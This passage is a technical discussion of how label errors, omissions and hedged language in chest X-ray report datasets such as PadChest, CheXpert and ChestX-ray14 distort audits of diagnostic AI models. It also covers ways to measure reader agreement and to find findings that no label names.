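The audit needs films selected without regard to their labels and readers who describe them in their own terms. Public datasets may be easier to start with because they already hold hundreds of thousands of labelled films, but most of their labels record only that a program matched a radiologist's report to a term on a fixed list. Such a label doesn't show whether other readers would use the same term, and a missing label can mean several different things.

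### Blank labels and the comparison group

To make the training labels for the 2026 competition, Dong and colleagues began with labels that the creators of PadChest had taken from Spanish radiology reports. One radiologist matched these to the competition's 30 categories, merging synonyms, spelling variants and overlapping terms, and left out labels with no clear equivalent. Each image received a one for every category with a matching label and a zero for the rest. An image whose only abnormality was air in the mediastinum, which matched no category, would therefore have 30 zeros.

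A film without pneumothorax that shows some other, unlabeled abnormality is a correct negative example for pneumothorax. But it is wrongly counted as normal if someone puts every film without a positive disease label in the normal group. Users can avoid this mistake by requiring a positive "Normal" label, which is one of the 30 categories. However, that label also comes from reports, which can omit abnormalities.

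In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked the ChestX-ray14 labels by viewing 50 films from each class. He accepted the existing label when he was unsure, but still agreed with only 76% of the "normal" labels.

Suppose an auditor measured specificity on films like these. If a share c of them show an abnormality, then

measured specificity = (1 − c) × true specificity + c × (1 − sensitivity to those abnormalities).

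Suppose 24% of the films labelled normal contain overlooked abnormalities (c = 0.24). A model with a true specificity of 0.90 that detects 80% of these abnormalities would have a measured specificity of only 0.73. A model with the same true specificity that flagged the abnormal films no more often than normal ones would measure 0.90, so the model that misses more disease would score higher. If an auditor raised the first model's threshold to restore its measured specificity, the model would also become less sensitive to findings, whether or not they can be named.

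The CheXpert label "No Finding" also covers films with abnormalities that have no CheXpert label of their own, including emphysema and hernias, according to *Deep Mining External Imperfect Data for Chest X-ray Disease Screening* (2020). In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) compared the labelling program's output with a radiologist's reading of 687 reports. The program's precision for "No Finding" was 0.382, so the radiologist agreed with about 26 of its 68 "No Finding" labels.

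That figure exaggerates the problem because the sample over-represented disease and included only 30 reports with no finding. If a third of reports had no finding and the program made errors at the same rates, its precision would be about 0.87. About one in eight of its "No Finding" labels would still be wrong, not counting errors from abnormalities the reports omitted.

Nabulsi and colleagues built a cleaner normal group with little manual work. Radiologists often reuse a standard text for a normal film, so the team found the most common report texts, confirmed by hand which ones described a normal film, and collected every film with one of those texts. For the test sets, radiologists examined the images and voted on the labels. A group built from standard texts may be too clean, though, because it leaves out healthy patients whose reports describe a harmless oddity.

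### What reports leave out

Oakden-Rayner judged the accuracy of the ChestX-ray14 labels himself and compared his results with the accuracy that the dataset's creators had estimated from report text. The table gives the share of labels judged correct in each assessment.

| Label | Creators' estimate | By eye, lenient rule | By eye, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 100% | 70% | 52% |
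| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |

The creators had tested their program on reports from another dataset, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Oakden-Rayner explains the gap by arguing that the program read the reports well but the reports described the images incompletely. Omissions can explain the errors among "normal" films, but not why a quarter of the films labelled as effusion did not appear to show one. For those films, the original radiologists may have relied on clinical information or seen fluid that was no longer visible in the smaller, lower-contrast public images. Oakden-Rayner acknowledges both limits on his review, and he was its only reader.

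Radiologists often omit findings that are unchanged or seem unimportant. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) note in *PadChest* that whether a radiologist mentions a pacemaker, old surgery or worn bones depends on the clinical context, the requesting department and the workload. They used the label "Unchanged" for reports that mentioned only a lack of change, to separate them from normal reports. In MURA, the limb dataset with poor labels for degenerative joint disease, many radiologists apparently took "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

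Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, measured omissions by asking two radiologists to review CheXpert films.

| Finding | Present on the film but missing from the report | Present on films whose reports did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38%) | 21 of 213 (10%) |
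| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 195 (7%) |

These rates are probably somewhat high, because a finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable. Reports omitted effusion least often when it was present, yet not mentioning it was the least reliable sign that a finding was absent. Effusion was so common in these patients that, even with few omissions, a fifth of those whose reports didn't mention it had it.

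Kobayashi and colleagues also tried to correct for omissions during training. Their method treats a film without a mention as unlabelled instead of negative. It computes the penalty as if every film were negative, then subtracts the part that the true positives would contribute:

(1 − α)R_N = R_all − αR_P,

where α is the true share of positives, and R_N, R_all and R_P are the average penalties for calling the finding absent on the true negatives, on all films and on the positives. When the researchers hid up to 30% of the positive mentions, a model with this correction kept a sensitivity of about 0.76, while the sensitivity of an uncorrected one fell steadily.

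The correction assumes that the positives in the reports are a random sample of all positives. That was not true of enlarged hearts in the real data, and for that finding the correction recovered no more omitted cases than ordinary training did. The correction also needs some reported positives to learn from, and a developer would have none for a finding that radiologists never describe in the same way.

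Better software for reading reports would not solve this problem either, because most of the findings still missing from the labels are also missing from the reports. In a check of 500 sentences from CT reports, *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026) found that a program had captured 97.9% of the findings in those sentences.

Another approach is to infer findings that a report omits. A report may say "congestive heart failure" without mentioning the enlarged heart that usually accompanies it. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, had experts list the usual signs of 14 diagnoses, then added each diagnosis's signs to any report that stated it. This method recovers only named findings that belong to a named disease.

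Omissions also affect how researchers score the text that vision-language models write. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote radiologists' reports in other styles without changing their clinical meaning. A panel of radiologists confirmed that the meaning was the same in 98.8% of 480 pairs of reports. On one common measure, shortening the normal findings in the reference reports moved the model CheXOne from third place to first.

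An automatic judge may even treat a blank in the opposite way from a training set. In an example from *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), two judges rejected the statement that a film showed no effusion, because the reference record did not mention effusions. They accepted the same statement once the record listed effusion as absent. A simple precaution, used in *CLEAR* (2025), is to store whether the report mentioned a finding separately from whether the finding is present.

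### What reports hedge

Radiologists also mention findings without committing to them. In 1,473 chest X-ray reports, Rabaey and colleagues counted 14,049 findings, of which 2,066 (about 15%) were tentative. The most common hedge was "or", ahead of "likely" and "may".

A radiologist who writes "atelectasis or consolidation" cannot choose between two established terms, while one who writes "prominent markings, of uncertain significance" may have no term for the finding. If the readers split evenly between atelectasis and consolidation, the audit's rule would put both films in the unnameable group, even though only the second report suggests a missing word. The auditor should therefore record which kind of disagreement occurred.

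Datasets usually discard this distinction. In CheXpert, Irvin and colleagues labelled pneumonia as positive in 4,576 studies and uncertain in 15,658. *RadVLM* (2025), which describes a vision-language model for chest X-rays, counts uncertain findings as absent. With CheXpert's original labels, that rule would make 77% of the studies labelled positive or uncertain for pneumonia negative.

No single rule for handling uncertain labels works for every finding. When Irvin and colleagues counted them as positive instead of negative, the AUC rose from 0.811 to 0.858 for atelectasis but fell from 0.932 to 0.899 for consolidation. Their validation set had only 200 studies, so these differences are imprecise. Radiologists also differ in how much they hedge. *CLEAR* notes that more cautious radiologists may choose "uncertain" even when the evidence suggests that a finding is present.

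### Merged, nested and catch-all labels

Merging synonyms, as Dong and colleagues did, is harmless, but treating every use of a word as the same finding can produce wrong labels. In ChestX-ray14, only 14% of the "emphysema" labels were correct, even by Oakden-Rayner's lenient rule. In 86% of the films, the finding was subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, rather than the lung disease, because the labelling program had matched the word "emphysema" without accounting for "subcutaneous".

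Other labels are nested. *MAIRA-2* (2024), which describes a report-writing model, arranges the CheXpert labels in a partial hierarchy. "Lung Opacity" includes oedema (fluid in the lungs), lesions, atelectasis and consolidation, which itself includes pneumonia. "Enlarged Cardiomediastinum", a widening of the heart or the structures around it, includes cardiomegaly.

The labels do not follow this hierarchy. Irvin and colleagues list 23,002 studies as positive for cardiomegaly but only 9,020 as positive for the broader label. At least 13,982 studies are therefore positive for cardiomegaly but not for the category that contains it. Even if every uncertain label for the broader category belonged to one of these studies, at least 3,834 would still be labeled negative or left blank.

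When a narrower label is positive but the broader category isn't, an auditor can easily fix the error by marking the broader category positive too. But an auditor can't infer a narrower label from a broader one. A film labelled only "Lung Opacity" might show a shadow that no radiologist could name more precisely, or one that a hurried radiologist left unnamed. *Chest x-ray automated triage* (2020) merges five CheXpert labels into a single "opacity" label, which hides which of the five a film originally had. It records the merged label as a confirmed negative when all five are negative or blank.

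PadChest has a finer hierarchy, with 174 findings in one tree and 19 diagnoses in another. This helps, but a reader may be able to name what a film shows at one level and not at the next, so the auditor has to choose the level before the readers start. A sensible choice is the broadest term that would still lead a doctor to the right next step.

Low agreement on a catch-all label is weak evidence that a finding has no name. Sharma, Long and colleagues (*CheXthought*, 2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries as they talked through CheXpert films, then mapped their findings to the 14 labels. For 22,712 films with at least two readers, the team calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers. They also measured how well the readers' findings matched the original report.

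| Label | Kappa between readers | Match with the original report |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 | 55.4% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 82.5% |
| Consolidation | 0.61 | 41.9% |
| Lung lesion | 0.60 | 30.0% |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 | 70.9% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.36 | 35.0% |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 37.4% |
| "Pleural Other" | 0.23 | 20.2% |

"Pleural Other" covers thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the lining around the lungs. Sharma and colleagues attribute its low kappa to readers naming these findings individually instead of using the umbrella term. Readers could agree that a film shows a calcified plaque and still appear to disagree about "Pleural Other". Fractures are also rare, but their kappa was 0.70, so rarity is not the main cause.

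Pneumonia probably has a low kappa because readers cannot diagnose it from the film alone. Bustos and colleagues keep findings and diagnoses in separate trees for this reason. An audit that asked readers for a diagnosis would count many films as unnameable even though every reader could name the visible findings.

### Several findings on one film

A single film can belong to both groups of cases. PadChest has 68,855 studies with a finding or diagnosis, and their reports list 177,628 findings, about 2.6 per study. If a film shows both an effusion and an unnameable patch of texture, a model may flag it because of the effusion, but the flag would count in the audit as a detection of the patch.

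In the worked example of the audit, the model flagged 92% of nameable cases and 69% of unnameable ones. Suppose those rates apply to films with one finding, and that half the films in the unnameable group also have a nameable finding. If the model detects the two findings independently, it would flag about 98% of the films with both findings and 83% of the whole group. The measured gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 9.

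Using only films with a single finding would avoid this, but it would exclude the sickest patients. The alternative is to audit each region separately, so that a model gets credit only if it points to the right place. That rules out most conventional classifiers, which give one score per film. A region-based audit also fails for findings without clear boundaries. In PadChest-GR, a subset of PadChest with labels that radiologists reviewed by hand, readers drew boxes around findings they could localise but did not have to box diffuse ones. Diffuse textures are also among the findings that readers are most likely to describe differently.

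For such films, the auditor could still use the whole image as the unit, as long as a radiologist has confirmed that nothing else on it is abnormal. The auditor would need to keep these results separate from those for regions, because pointing to a small shadow is a different task from flagging a whole film.

### Readers, vocabularies and new names

Whether a case is nameable depends partly on who reads it. In Sharma and colleagues' study, kappa across the 14 labels was 0.68 among second-year trainees and 0.79 among fully trained radiologists, so a panel of trainees would put more films in the unnameable group. Jeong and colleagues note that the choice between near-synonyms such as "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged cardiac silhouette" reflects training, specialty and local convention. A panel from several countries needs a longer list of synonyms, or its members will seem to disagree about findings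 they all recognise.

Medical vocabularies cannot replace the panel. RadLex, a vocabulary for radiology, has tens of thousands of terms, and SNOMED CT, which covers medicine in general, has hundreds of thousands of concepts. Both are far finer than any label schema. Yet when doctors labelled PadChest with codes from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links many such vocabularies, they found no exact match for some relevant entities and gave them labels without codes. A finding can therefore have a usable name without a code, and radiologists do not necessarily use every term that has one.

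Label names also change over time. PadChest's published labels date from 2019. *UMLS-ChestNet* (2020) used a version of the PadChest hierarchy that included COVID-19 pneumonia. The radiologist who first read an early patient's film could not have given it that label.

The new term for COVID-19 went into the tree of diagnoses because confirming the disease takes a laboratory test. Radiologists could already describe the shadows in the lungs. Many early COVID-19 films would therefore have counted as nameable from the start if the rule required naming the visible finding, but would have moved from unnameable to nameable within months if it required naming the disease. The auditor should record the readers' exact words and the date so that a later team can sort the same films again by newer usage.

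### Grading agreement instead of splitting it

A two-way split treats a small difference in agreement as a difference in kind, since one reader's choice of word can move a case from one group to the other. A graded measure would instead give each case the share of reader pairs that used the same term:

A = Σ nₜ(nₜ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of readers and nₜ is the number who used term t. With five readers, A is 1 if all agree, 0.6 if four agree, 0.4 for a three-two split and 0 if everyone uses a different term.

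Sharma and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between grading labels by kappa and dividing them into two groups. Across all 14 labels, kappa accounts for about 45% of the variation in how well readers matched the original report. Splitting the labels between consolidation (kappa 0.61) and lung lesion (0.60) accounts for only 28%, and moving the boundary to just below lung lesion lowers this to 14%. Separating only the four labels with the highest kappa does slightly better than the graded measure, at 49%, but nobody could have known in advance to put the boundary there.

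This comparison has only 14 points, concerns labels instead of individual films, and predicts agreement with a report rather than a model's performance. It does show how much a result can depend on where the line between two groups is drawn. An auditor could avoid this dependence by plotting the model's sensitivity against A. If sensitivity fell steadily as agreement fell, and more steeply than it does for human readers, that would be better evidence than a gap between two groups.

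With five readers, the graded measure gives only a coarse estimate for each film. If 70% of radiologists would use one term for a finding and 30% another, A should be 0.58, but a panel of five would produce a value of 1 about 17% of the time and 0.4 about 44%. The measure also counts near-agreement, such as "opacity" and "consolidation", as disagreement unless the auditor adds a hierarchy of terms.

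A low value also doesn't necessarily mean that a word is missing, because the film may be of poor quality. Sharma and colleagues' readers used hedging language in 84% of their descriptions of technically poor films and 44% of their descriptions of good ones. The auditor should therefore compare films of similar quality.

A hospital still has to decide whether to deploy the product, and a rule fixed in advance is easier to apply than a graded measure. The hospital can use the split to make that decision and the graded measure to check whether the result depends on where the boundary is drawn.

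### Finding films that no search term describes

All these methods need cases whose findings fit no category, but the usual way of building a test set removes them. Dong and colleagues selected only PadChest-GR films with at least one of the competition's 36 categories, 30 labelled and six withheld. A film whose only abnormality lay outside those 36 could be in the training data, labelled zero for all 30 training categories, but not in the test set.

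Their small test set from the NIH also removed disagreement. Its two radiologists disagreed on 53 candidate films, and a third radiologist accepted 49 of them. Those 49 make up 62% of the 79 films in the final set, but the final labels are binary and don't record the initial disagreement. The films that the competition dropped may include some on which every reader saw an abnormality that fitted none of the six labels.

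Oakden-Rayner gave up on relabelling ChestX-ray14 from scratch partly because he could find no consistent difference between its labels for consolidation, infiltration and pneumonia, and any labels he assigned would have been idiosyncratic. This was a sensible way to avoid criticising the dataset unfairly, but it left the most ambiguous films without better labels.

Searching reports for vague descriptions, or searching for films labelled "Lung Opacity" with no more specific label, would miss any finding that the radiologist left out or described with a familiar term that didn't fit. A program could instead search for films that readers are likely to disagree about. Sharma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to predict such disagreement from the image alone. But readers also disagree about faint findings and poor-quality films, and the program might miss the same subtle abnormalities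 as the model under test.

Consecutive sampling takes every film from a set period, so it does not depend on search terms. The number of films needed depends on how rare the cases are. In PadChest, dextrocardia, a heart on the right side of the chest, appears in 14 of 109,931 studies, so an auditor would need about 785,000 studies to find 100 examples. Unnameable findings as a group are probably more common than dextrocardia. Even so, collecting the 10,000 abnormal films the audit might need would take about 16,000 consecutive studies at a hospital like PadChest's.

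Free marking, in which readers outline anything abnormal and name it only if they can, is the most direct way to find the abnormalities that consecutive sampling adds, but it is slow. Sharma and colleagues' readers, who traced regions while explaining their reasoning aloud, averaged 6.9 minutes per reading. At that rate, five readers would need about 5,750 hours for 10,000 films. If one reader marked every film and the other four marked only the tenth that the first found difficult, the total would fall to about 1,600 hours. However, this would miss films whose findings the first reader named confidently but the others would have named differently. Either approach should be faster if readers don't explain their marks.

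Neither method finds an abnormality that every reader overlooks. Follow-up can reveal one, because a later diagnosis or operation does not depend on what anyone wrote about the film. The auditor has to wait months or years for it, and cannot always tell whether the disease was already present when the film was taken. A radiologist who knows the outcome may also see a shadow that no one could reasonably have noticed beforehand. Auditors can limit this bias by mixing the films with similar ones from patients who stayed well, and asking readers who do not know the outcomes to mark them all.
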